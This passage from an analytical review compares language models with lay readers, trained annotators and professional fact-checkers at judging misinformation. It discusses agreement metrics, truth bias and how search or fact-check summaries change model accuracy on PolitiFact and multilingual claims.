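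A difference in threshold also affects error consistency, because people then make most of their mistakes on false claims and the model makes most of its on true ones. Error consistency is zero overall, but 0.18 for the true claims and 0.02 for the false ones. It helps to report the two groups separately, because the overall value doesn't show that people and the model have a slight tendency to doubt the same true claims.

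In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image-recognition networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency was 0.331 between people, 0.068 between people and a standard network, and 0.711 between two different networks. The researchers conclude that people and the networks very likely use different strategies, but warn that high error consistency would not prove that two judges work in the same way.

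The table gives the invented results and the question that each measure helps to answer.

| Measure | Invented result | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | People 70%, model 70% | Is the model right? With professional labels: does it give the professionals' verdict? |
| Macro F1 | People 0.70, model 0.68 | The same as accuracy, with rare verdicts given equal weight |
| Discernment (d′) | People 1.09, model 1.60 | Is the model right, apart from any general lean? |
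| Truth bias | People 60%, model 24% | Does it judge as the public does? (overall lean) |
| Response threshold (c) | People −0.29, model +0.95 | Does it judge as the public does? (caution) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | Does it give the professionals' verdict, or the public's, depending on the other judge? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.14 | The same as kappa; also, how far do people agree among themselves? |
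| Rank correlation | 0.32 | Does it put claims in the same order as professionals or the public? |
| Error consistency | 0 | Does it make the same mistakes as the public? |

### The human–human ceiling

Model–human agreement means little without human–human agreement on the same items, calculated in the same way. Researchers often call the human–human figure a ceiling. A kappa of 0.24 between a model and people looks poor on its own, but if two groups of people judging the same claims reached only 0.25, the model would agree with people about as much as they agree with each other.

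Professional fact-checkers can agree surprisingly little with one another, which limits how closely a model can match them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three fact-checkers research 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They could label each article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. All three chose the same label for 49% of the articles, and a version of kappa for more than two judges was 0.38. Their more detailed accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 across all articles and 0.56 for political ones.

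Allen and colleagues then compared the fact-checkers with lay people who saw only each article's headline, opening lines and publisher. The average rating of 22 lay people correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, while individual fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. Averages contain less random error than individual ratings, so two averages tend to correlate more strongly, and the higher figure does not show that the crowd was better than a fact-checker. The same problem arises when a study compares a model with a crowd's average but compares people with one another individually.

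Published verdicts can give a much higher ceiling. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) found only one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, after some adjustment of the ratings. Agreement among annotators who work from prepared evidence falls in between. For *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), two annotators judged each claim using a fact-checking article, and alpha was 0.64.

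Fact-checkers can disagree even when they see the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more*, five medical experts checked the same five claims against the same evidence, and their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of changes to the task.

For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims taken from chatbots' answers about the news. They were told to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim, but their alpha on the final test set was still only 0.39. From the experts' written reasons, the researchers concluded that most disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts, so professionals also differ in their response thresholds. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably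 differ over how much evidence "most" requires.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a political science paper, examines this ceiling most closely. It used 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, with 100 texts per task. Each task came from a different published study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts themselves and did not discuss difficult cases. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts using the same written rules.

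| Tasks | Alpha between humans | Alpha between models and humans, without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did worse than the others, which agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other. In the lower group, these other models agreed with the coders slightly more than the coders agreed with each other, which shows that agreement between coders is a benchmark and not an upper limit.

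Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the higher group, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time on average when the other two coders gave a text the same label, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people.

Unclear rules caused some of the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement between the coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

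The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. The workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. For two of the tasks, outside specialists labelled the same 20 texts. These specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed most.

These results are good evidence that a model can disagree with one person's label without being wrong, but they are weaker evidence about fact-checking. The coders had no training or practice round, so the human benchmark is probably lower than a trained team would set. The coders and models also judged what a text contains, not whether it is true. Thirteen models and three people could all agree that a tweet says Florida ranks first in access to prekindergarten, but checking that claim requires looking at the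 rankings.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers can use human–human agreement as a benchmark, but they still need a rule for deciding when a model is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and calculates the share of items on which the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator does, and the share on which the reverse is true. The model wins against that annotator if its share is significantly higher, after an allowance for the greater cost of human work. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

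This requires the same people to judge every item, which crowd studies rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test without this requirement. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the researcher can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. If human alpha is 0.40, for example, disagreement is 0.60 and the mixed panel's alpha may fall by up to 0.06.

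Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. The results depended heavily on the task, so passing on one kind of judgment is weak evidence that a model would pass on another. None of the datasets involves judging whether news claims are true.

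The test has two limits that matter especially for misinformation. First, it cannot detect errors that people and the model share. If both rate the same popular falsehood as true, replacing a person with the model does not lower agreement, so the model can pass while being wrong. Second, a pass means little when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement among the crowd workers in the 2020 PolitiFact experiment was below 0.2.

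Researchers who want a model to stand in for the public need an even stricter test, because a model can raise a panel's agreement by removing real differences of opinion among people. Omar and colleagues offer a version of the test that also fails a model if it makes the panel's labels noticeably more uniform than those of people alone.

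## How models compare with lay readers and trained annotators

Direct comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether models or ordinary people are better at judging misinformation. Much of the conflict comes from differences in who the people were, what they judged and what counted as a correct answer.

### Accuracy on posts, questions and claims

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared how four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 and students at the University of Bristol judged social media posts. The posts came from MuMiN, a collection whose reference verdicts come from several fact-checking organisations. A panel of 18 students was right 70.1% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the four models, which was right 67.2% of the time.

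The students were not a typical lay baseline. The researchers picked 25 from 560 applicants, all with at least a year's experience of X, and aimed for a mix of ages and political views. They then kept 18, partly for matching the fact-checkers' labels on the same posts and partly for tending to agree with the majority. The panel therefore probably scored higher than an unselected group would have. When software sorted the original annotators into three clusters, one cluster had an accuracy of only 39%.

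The model's score also depends on the prompt. The abstract gives GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as 67.2% when it is told to reason step by step, but the detailed results give 72.1% for the same prompt. The higher figure would put the model ahead of the panel.

Neither lead means much. The published percentages imply that the models judged 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation, so the gap between 67.2% and 70.1% is about two posts. A judge that called every post misinformation would have scored 72.1%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of misinformation at 88%, and such a judge would then have done better still.) The same percentages show how each model reached its score:

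| Judge | Accuracy | Misinformation posts flagged | Accurate posts accepted | Discernment (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.2% | 36 of 44 | 5 of 17 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 27 of 44 | 12 of 17 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 30 of 44 | 8 of 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 26 of 44 | 11 of 17 | 0.61 |
| Always "misinformation" | 72.1% | 44 of 44 | 0 of 17 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate of the four models because it flagged 48 of the 61 posts, but it was the worst at distinguishing misinformation from accurate posts. The student panel flagged an even larger share. It caught 92% of the misinformation, but its reported figures imply that it accepted only one or two in ten of the accurate posts. Seventeen accurate posts are too few to rank the models by how well they distinguished the two, but enough to show that high accuracy on this test came mainly from flagging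 most posts.

Wojtczak and colleagues also describe three posts that the students generally treated as misinformation and the models did not. One hinted sarcastically at corruption by a political figure, and the models read it as ordinary political opinion. Another recommended raw vegetable juice for serious illnesses, and the models read it as a personal story. The last made a doubtful claim about pregnancy in a tone of surprise. The researchers chose these posts because the models had failed on them, so the posts illustrate a kind of error but don't show how common it is.

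The gap was much wider on questions about what a post's author intended and how readers would take it. GPT-4 Turbo matched the panel's answer 23.8% of the time and individual students about 60%, though the students' figure is slightly inflated because each student's own answer counted towards the panel's. The model's low score shows only that it disagreed with these students, because there is no reference verdict for a stranger's intentions.

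In *Who Detects Better?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, models were generally more accurate than people, though weaker in assessments that required reasoning. Five models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and 251 people answered 346 questions based on five kinds of error, such as errors of common sense, reasoning and logic. The published abstract gives no scores, so it is unclear how much more accurate the models were.

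The two results are compatible. General knowledge is often enough to spot a mistake in a question, and large models have more of it than most people. But judging a sarcastic post requires guessing what its author meant.

The date of the claims may matter too. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, tested GPT-4o on 70 questions from before its training cutoff in November 2023 and 70 from after. Its accuracy was 78% on the older questions and 71% on the newer ones. The difference is about five questions and could be due to chance, but a model would be expected to do worse on events it cannot have learned about. People who had GPT-4o's help scored between 79% and 85% on the older questions, depending on their education, compared with 78% for the model alone.

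Giving models documents changes the comparison again. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Crowdsourcing for Fact-Checking* (Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) found that models with retrieved evidence were good at detecting clear misinformation, while crowd workers handled subtler distinctions better. Crowds are a modest standard for such distinctions, since those in the PolitiFact experiments could not reliably separate neighbouring ratings. Unlike GPT-4o in *CANDY*, the models with retrieved evidence did better on newer statements, perhaps because documents can supply information missing from their training. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Costabile, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated crowds of small models, also given evidence, beat a human crowd on claims from 2022.

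Documents improve a judge's accuracy only if the judge can cope with misleading ones. In *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), four people and several models judged 64 political claims with and without documents, some of which were misleading. The two people who knew little about politics became more accurate with the documents, but the same material easily misled the models. The other two people, who had PhD-level training in related fields, were accurate either way. With only two people in each group, these results do little more than justify a larger experiment.

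### Agreement with annotators' labels

Many researchers measure how often a model gives the same label as their own annotators, rather than comparing it with a fact-checker's verdict. Agreement can be high when both the model and the annotators have good evidence. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), three postgraduate computer science students used reference information to label 100 web articles for misinformation, bias, propaganda and deceptive titles. A system built on Llama 3.3 70B correlated above 0.8 with the students' majority vote on all four tasks.

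Models with similar scores can make different mistakes. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok search results about breast cancer, compared three models with human labels on 50 items. The figures imply that people had marked 19 items as misinformation. The model the study calls Nano missed three of these and wrongly flagged three others. Mini missed six and wrongly flagged none. Both were 88% accurate, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.73, but Mini would leave twice as much health misinformation in place. The third model, Gemini, missed seven and wrongly flagged one, for a kappa of 0.64.

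*From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compares two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper, with eight model judges. The researchers used software to extract short statements of the core messages in collections of disinformation, for example that markets manage energy production better than governments do. The annotators decided whether each statement could serve as a disinformation narrative. If so, they matched it to one of four existing labels, or chose "Other" if it was on the same topic but fit none of the four, or "None" if it was on a different topic. Two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, did the same task, each in four professional roles such as journalist and fact-checker.

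Across four sets of statements, kappa on the yes-or-no question was 0.50–0.58 between the two human annotators and 0.53–0.64 between the models and the annotators. On these numbers alone, each model agreed with the annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other.

The two models, however, agreed with each other (kappa 0.76–0.83) far more than with the people, and Gemma answered "yes" more often than either person in every set. In one set of 392 statements, 76 received an "Other" label from at least one person, but all eight model judges chose "Other" for only 12 of those.

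The headline figures favor the models, and a fair comparison would lower the model–human kappa and raise the human–human kappa. The model–human kappa covers only statements that had a majority answer among the people, and two people have a majority only when they agree. The human–human kappa also covers the statements on which they disagreed.

The count of 12 out of 76 makes the models look worse than they were, because it requires all eight model judges to agree. The two people both chose "Other" for only 22 of the 76 statements, while at least four of the eight model judges chose it for 36. If four votes are enough, people and models together put 116 statements under "Other" and agreed on 31% of them, compared with 29% for the two people. Pooling two people's choices makes a match more likely, but the models' failure on this label was clearly smaller than the count suggests. Gemma's tendency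 to answer "yes" and the close agreement between the models are better evidence that the models judged differently from people.

The comparison also depends on whether the human baseline comes from trained annotators or lay readers. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, crowd workers agreed with the trained coders less than the models did, on both the more and the less reliable tasks. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage the use of chatbots, so the gap probably reflects the workers' own judgment. The same model answers could look close to human judgment when compared with trained coders, but much less so when compared with crowd workers.

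### Judging what readers will find credible

Some researchers want to know how believable readers will find a false article, and an accurate model can predict this poorly.

*Beyond Surface Judgments* (Xu, Zheng et al., 2026) tested eight leading models as stand-ins for readers. It compared the models' ratings with 2,043 human ratings of 290 disinformation articles written by language models, covering how credible the articles seemed and whether readers would share them. The models were typically harsher than the readers, and their rankings of the articles only weakly matched the readers' rankings. They gave more weight to logical rigour and marked emotional writing down more heavily. They also agreed with one another far more than with the readers, so checking one model against another would have given a researcher false confidence in the models as stand-ins. Relying on the models' harsh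 ratings would lead a researcher to underestimate how many readers an article could convince, though such ratings may be good fact-checking.

Model and human judgments were also only weakly related in *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o-mini estimated how credible an average reader would find short texts that it and three other models had generated. Two people then rated 180 of the texts for how trustworthy they would feel to an average reader. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the average of the two people's ratings, while the people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with each other. Averaging the people's ratings raises the first figure, so the real gap is probably wider. The people also compared texts in pairs. In 46 pairs, the model had accepted one text and rejected the other, and both people preferred the same text. They preferred the accepted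 text in 29 of those pairs, which is not reliably better than chance.

Few of these texts were misinformation, although they were supposed to be. When annotators checked 150 that the model had accepted, they found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none demonstrably false. The experiment therefore measures how well a model predicts people's trust in mostly plausible statements, and provides little evidence about whether a model would spot the falsehoods that people believe.

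The same split appears when models rate whole news outlets. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 US and German outlets with expert ratings and public surveys. The models were consistently close to the experts, but their agreement with the public was weaker and more variable. For US outlets, all three were closest to the views of people on the centre-left. A public average combines groups that disagree, and a model can be much closer to one group than to another.

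### Truth bias and the hotel reviews

Models judged disinformation articles more harshly than people did, but they have a reputation for being too trusting, largely because of research on lie detection. In 2024, the communication researchers David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock reported that early chatbots called 67–99% of messages truthful, depending on the prompt, and concluded that generative AI is more truth-biased than people are.

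Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, repeated part of that work with newer models. They took 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half deceptive, and asked each model whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. One prompt was neutral, another mentioned that the text might be deceptive, and a third stated that half the reviews were. In the main comparison, which covered three pairs of models, each pair from one company, truth bias averaged 71% for the non-reasoning models and 59% for the reasoning models.

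| Model | Truth bias: neutral prompt | Deception mentioned | Told half are deceptive | Average truth bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 57.2% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% | 69.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 66.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 44.8% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 55.3% | 52.3% |
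| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 78.7% | 56.7% |

The averages combine opposite results from different companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models had lower truth bias than their non-reasoning counterparts, but DeepSeek's had much higher truth bias. A comparison of six models from three companies cannot show that reasoning itself reduces truth bias, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

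The paper also states that truth bias in reasoning models is still above human benchmarks. This claim is unsupported, because the paper gives no human figure for these reviews, and it cannot be true of every model. The paper defines a judge as truth-biased if it calls more than 50% of messages truthful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 44.8%, so any truth-biased group of people would call more messages truthful than this model did. With the prompt that mentioned deception, o3 also fell just below 50%. The claim may well hold for GPT-4.1 and R1.

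A model's truth bias is also a poor guide to how well it detects deception. DeepSeek V3 split its answers almost evenly between "truthful" and "deceptive", but its accuracy was barely better than guessing. GPT-4.1 had a strong truth bias, accepting 98% of the honest reviews and 84% of the deceptive ones across the three prompts. Yet it was about as good as o3 at telling the two apart, with a d′ of about 1.07 compared with 1.03 for o3. o3's accuracy was 12 points higher because its response threshold was less biased towards "truthful" (a c of −0.14, compared with −1.52 for GPT-4.1). The d′ for GPT-4.1 is a rough estimate because it depends on the handful of honest reviews that the model rejected.

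The wording of the prompt can easily move the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled two thirds of the reviews truthful under the neutral prompt, but fewer than a third when the prompt mentioned deception. This may help explain why models seem too ready to accept claims in one study and too ready to reject them in another. Wojtczak and colleagues, for example, asked whether posts were misinformation, which itself invites suspicion, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected most of the accurate ones.

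Results from hotel reviews may not carry over to factual claims, because judging whether a reviewer is honest differs from judging whether a claim is true. A judge can know or look up whether Florida led the country in access to prekindergarten, but has only the wording to go on when deciding whether an anonymous reviewer was honest about a hotel room. Decades of research on deception have found that verbal signs of lying are faint and unreliable. A review's honesty can also differ from its accuracy, since an honest guest may misremember the price of breakfast and a paid reviewer who never visited may describe the pool correctly.

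With so little evidence in the text, a judge has to rely on an assumption about how often people lie. Trusting most reviews is sensible if most reviewers are honest, but it leads to many errors when half of them are lying, as in this experiment. A model that accepts a false claim about a published ranking makes a different kind of mistake, which better knowledge or a search could have prevented.

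## How models compare with professional fact-checkers, and what evidence changes

Matching professional fact-checkers is harder than matching lay readers, because a model has to apply the fact-checkers' rules about context and emphasis as well as get the facts right. DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek claims that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and October 2024. For each claim, the models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not enough information". The scores below cover the 6,137 claims for which every model gave a usable answer in every condition. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher.

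### From memory to web search

The table gives macro F1 for some of the models. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not test.

| Model | Closed-book | Web search | Six summaries of fact-checks | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
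| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |

In the closed-book test, the nine standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the claims (31%) False, so answering "False" every time would have been 31% accurate. Eight of the nine models were less accurate than that, partly because "Not enough information" was never counted as correct. They still had higher macro F1 scores than the 0.08 that answering "False" every time would earn.

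The low scores also limit the concern that models learned PolitiFact's verdicts in training, since the models evidently could not recall most of them.

Reasoning helped a little at best. o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini's reasoning model did slightly worse than the standard version. One would expect this if the models mainly lacked facts.

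Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but not Google's. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.76. Both Gemini models scored slightly lower with search, perhaps because they hardly used it. Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to a web page in 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking in none.

### What the score of 0.90 measures

Giving models summaries of fact-checks raised their macro F1 by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90, the best result for a standard model. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model given the right summary could score well by repeating the verdict. The retrieval software ranked the right summary among its top three results for 96% of claims and among its top six for 98%.

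The scores for individual ratings suggest that GPT-4o did copy the verdicts. Half True is usually hard to match, because it depends on how much weight a fact-checker gives to missing context. With search and summaries together, GPT-4o gave the right rating to 97% of Half True claims. In Quelle and Bovet's (2023) *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, the older GPT-4 searched Google with PolitiFact's pages removed and matched only 4% of Half True ratings. Copying explains the jump from 4% to 97% much more easily than improvement in the model does, though a newer model might be somewhat better at judging half-truths. GPT-4o's weakest category was Pants on Fire, at 64%, and the software was also worse at finding the right summary for those claims.

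Web search can also lead a model to the published fact-check. When GPT-4o searched without the summaries, 46% of its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their results support the claim about access but can't support the one about reasoning, because the information the models received included the answer. A fairer test would remove the matching article from the collection, so the model had to use related material. Deleting the final verdict from each summary might not be enough, because GPT-3.5 had the verdict in its input when it wrote the summary.

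For a few claims in the experiment, the software failed to find the matching summary, so the models had no fact-check to copy. "Not enough information" would then have been the sensible answer, but the models often gave a rating anyway. Models are always in this position when they judge a claim that nobody has checked yet.

The method is still useful because rumours come back, often in new wording, and a platform that wants to label each new version needs software that finds the existing fact-check and reports its verdict correctly. On this evidence, several models from 2024 and 2025 could do that well, although the smallest one tested scored no higher than 0.44 even with the verdicts in its prompt.

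### Evidence without the answer

Quelle and Bovet came closer to testing whether models can check a claim themselves. They took 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each claim with its speaker and date. In one condition, the models answered without searching the web. In the other, they could write up to three Google queries and read previews of ten results for each, with PolitiFact's pages filtered out.

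When the six ratings are grouped into true or false, search raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 64% to 73% and GPT-4's from 75% to 78%. GPT-4o gained far more when it could find PolitiFact's own articles. The two studies used different models, search tools and measures, so the filter explains only part of the difference. The filter also let through articles from other fact-checkers. In one printed example, the search results include a CNN fact-check of a similar statement by the same politician.

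GPT-4's accuracy figures probably leave out many claims. Half the claims in the set were false. Without search, GPT-4 answered "false" in only 23% of cases, yet the paper reports that it caught 83% of the false claims. Both figures can be right only if the accuracy calculation excludes claims that GPT-4 called "uncertain". The 75% and 78% may therefore refer to different sets of claims.

Even with every fact-checking site removed, a model may see evidence that no fact-checker could have had at the time. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, cite the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and allowed it again in May 2021, after people had started to take the idea seriously. To measure how much hindsight helps, Lu and Setiawan dated the web evidence in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with human verdicts. Of the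 evidence they could date reliably, 19% was newer than the claim.

A model was right on 84.4% of claims when it could read evidence from any date, and on 78.2% when it could read only evidence from before the claim. Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of that gap to hindsight and the rest to the model having less to read. In a second collection, which contained little later evidence, the date limit made almost no difference.

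They also tested how much a model relies on memory. Qwen3-14B judged 2,554 claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names replaced by placeholders. It accepted 42% of the true claims in their original form and 13% with the names hidden. For instance, it labelled the claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true, but the same claim about "[GPE_1]" as certainly false. Lu and Setiawan think the model had learned how events turned out. Their explanation is supported by an older model, which could not have learned the outcomes and did not show the same drop. But hiding the names also makes the claims impossible to check, so we would expect any judge to lose some accuracy.

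Models judge claims less accurately when software has to find the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), models were 14 to 22 points more accurate with a dataset's reference evidence than with passages retrieved by software. One leading commercial model did worse with the retrieved passages than with the claim alone. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when a system had to search full stores of evidence. On Wikipedia, the loss came from claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The system gave verdicts on these claims that the evidence did not justify, as the models in DeVerna's experiment did when the right summary was missing.

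### Six ratings or two

Studies of the same models on the same archive can report accuracy of nearly 80% or about 35%, depending on how many rating categories they use. Quelle and Bovet scored the same answers both ways, and the table shows their results for GPT-4 with search. The middle column only requires an answer to fall on the correct side of the scale, with Half True counted as true.

| PolitiFact's rating | GPT-4 on the right side | GPT-4 gives the exact rating |
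|---|---|---|
| True | 85% | 33% |
| Mostly True | 81% | 61% |
| Half True | 67% | 4% |
| Mostly False | 56% | 41% |
| False | 86% | 56% |
| Pants on Fire | 94% | 12% |
| Average | 78% | 34% |

Out of every 100 claims, GPT-4 gave the exact rating for 34, a different rating on the right side for 44, and a rating on the wrong side for 22. Chance explains some of the difference between the two-level and six-level scores, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score, GPT-4 gets 0.56 on two levels and 0.21 on six. Macro F1 can make a six-level result look even worse if the model rarely uses one of the ratings.

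Most of GPT-4's mismatches were therefore about degree. Professionals could plausibly disagree on many of the same claims, especially when choosing between False and Pants on Fire. PolitiFact's published ratings don't show how often they would, but *@Grok Is This True?* provides a rough guide. In that study, professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time, while Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The two chatbots were thus 6 to 10 points below the rate of agreement among professionals, a much smaller gap than if they were compared with perfect agreement.

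Two of Quelle and Bovet's examples show different kinds of mismatch between the model and PolitiFact. In the first, Donald Trump said that the Obama administration had paid Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". The model found that the payment was real but that people disputed whether it was a ransom, and it answered "half-true". PolitiFact accepted much the same facts but rated the claim Mostly False. Two journalists could easily disagree in the same way, yet this counts as an error even on the two-level scale. In the second, the model made an ordinary mistake about ownership. Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch were no longer US companies, and the model answered "False". Foreign companies had bought both brewers, and PolitiFact rated the statement True.

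Disagreement among fact-checkers also can't explain why GPT-4 almost never matched a Half True rating. Random differences of opinion would spread answers around the middle of the scale, but GPT-4 seems to have rarely given middle ratings.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested a GPT-based classifier on 2,159 PolitiFact claims, using scores from 0 to 1 for how misleading each claim was instead of labels. The average scores followed the professionals' order, rising from 0.66 for True claims to 0.76 for Mostly True, 0.87 for Mostly False and 0.92 for False. But all four averages were high, and at the researchers' chosen cutoff, the classifier caught 92% of the false and mostly false claims but also wrongly flagged 48% of the true and mostly true ones as misleading.

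Models may also reach the same verdict as professionals through different reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) divided people's and models' reasoning about scientific claims into short chains of argument and compared them. Only 19% of GPT-5's chains, 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 10% of Qwen3-32B's matched a human one. Even so, between 80% and 87% of each model's chains passed the study's checks for relevance and sufficiency. Claude's chains passed most often, but it predicted verdicts poorly, so arguments that looked sound did not guarantee a correct answer.

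### Which claims and languages models get wrong

PolitiFact covers mostly US politics in English. For *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages from fact-checking organisations around the world, dated from 2007 to 2024. Five models, working closed-book, labelled the claims true, false or "no verdict". Unlike Quelle and Bovet, the researchers counted half-true claims as false.

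| Model | Gave a verdict | Accuracy when it did | Correct verdicts as a share of all claims | Accuracy on "facts" | Accuracy on "opinions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 73% | 42% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 69% | 58% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 64% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 55% | 41% | 45% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 53% | 34% | 43% | 61% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it gave a verdict, but it declined to judge 43% of the claims, so GPT-3.5 gave more correct verdicts overall. GPT-4o's caution is useful if a person checks the claims it declines to judge, but otherwise it leaves many more claims unchecked than GPT-3.5 does.

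All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions, by 10 to 19 points. Saju and colleagues suggest that models rely on tone and plausibility, which help less when a claim is a plain statement about the world. This is possible, but the division into facts and opinions is doubtful. GPT-3.5 assigned the labels, and although a check of 50 claims found only two errors, one of the printed examples labelled an opinion is a well-known false factual claim, in German, that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. If the "opinions" contain more conspiracy theories and slanted attacks, a larger share of them will be false, and any model that tends to answer "false" will score higher on them. Accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right.

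The more detailed error rates are for GPT-3.5 only. It was wrong on 37% of claims about the economy and environment and 22% of those about health. Its error rate also varied by language, from 12.5% in Dutch and 17% in German to 46% in Arabic and 50% in Serbian, which is no better than chance. The error rate was highest, at 68%, for Serbian claims about the economy that dated from before 2019 and were stated as facts.

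Some of this variation comes from differences between fact-checkers. An organisation that mostly debunks viral hoaxes produces an easier set of claims than one that checks ministers' statistics, whatever the language. Quelle and Bovet avoided this problem by testing GPT-3.5 on the same claims in the original language and in English translation. Without search, its accuracy rose from 27% to 60% when Telugu claims were translated into English, and from 41% to 68% for Persian claims. The language itself therefore affects accuracy, but translation into English does not always help, since GPT-3.5 was more accurate on French claims in the original.

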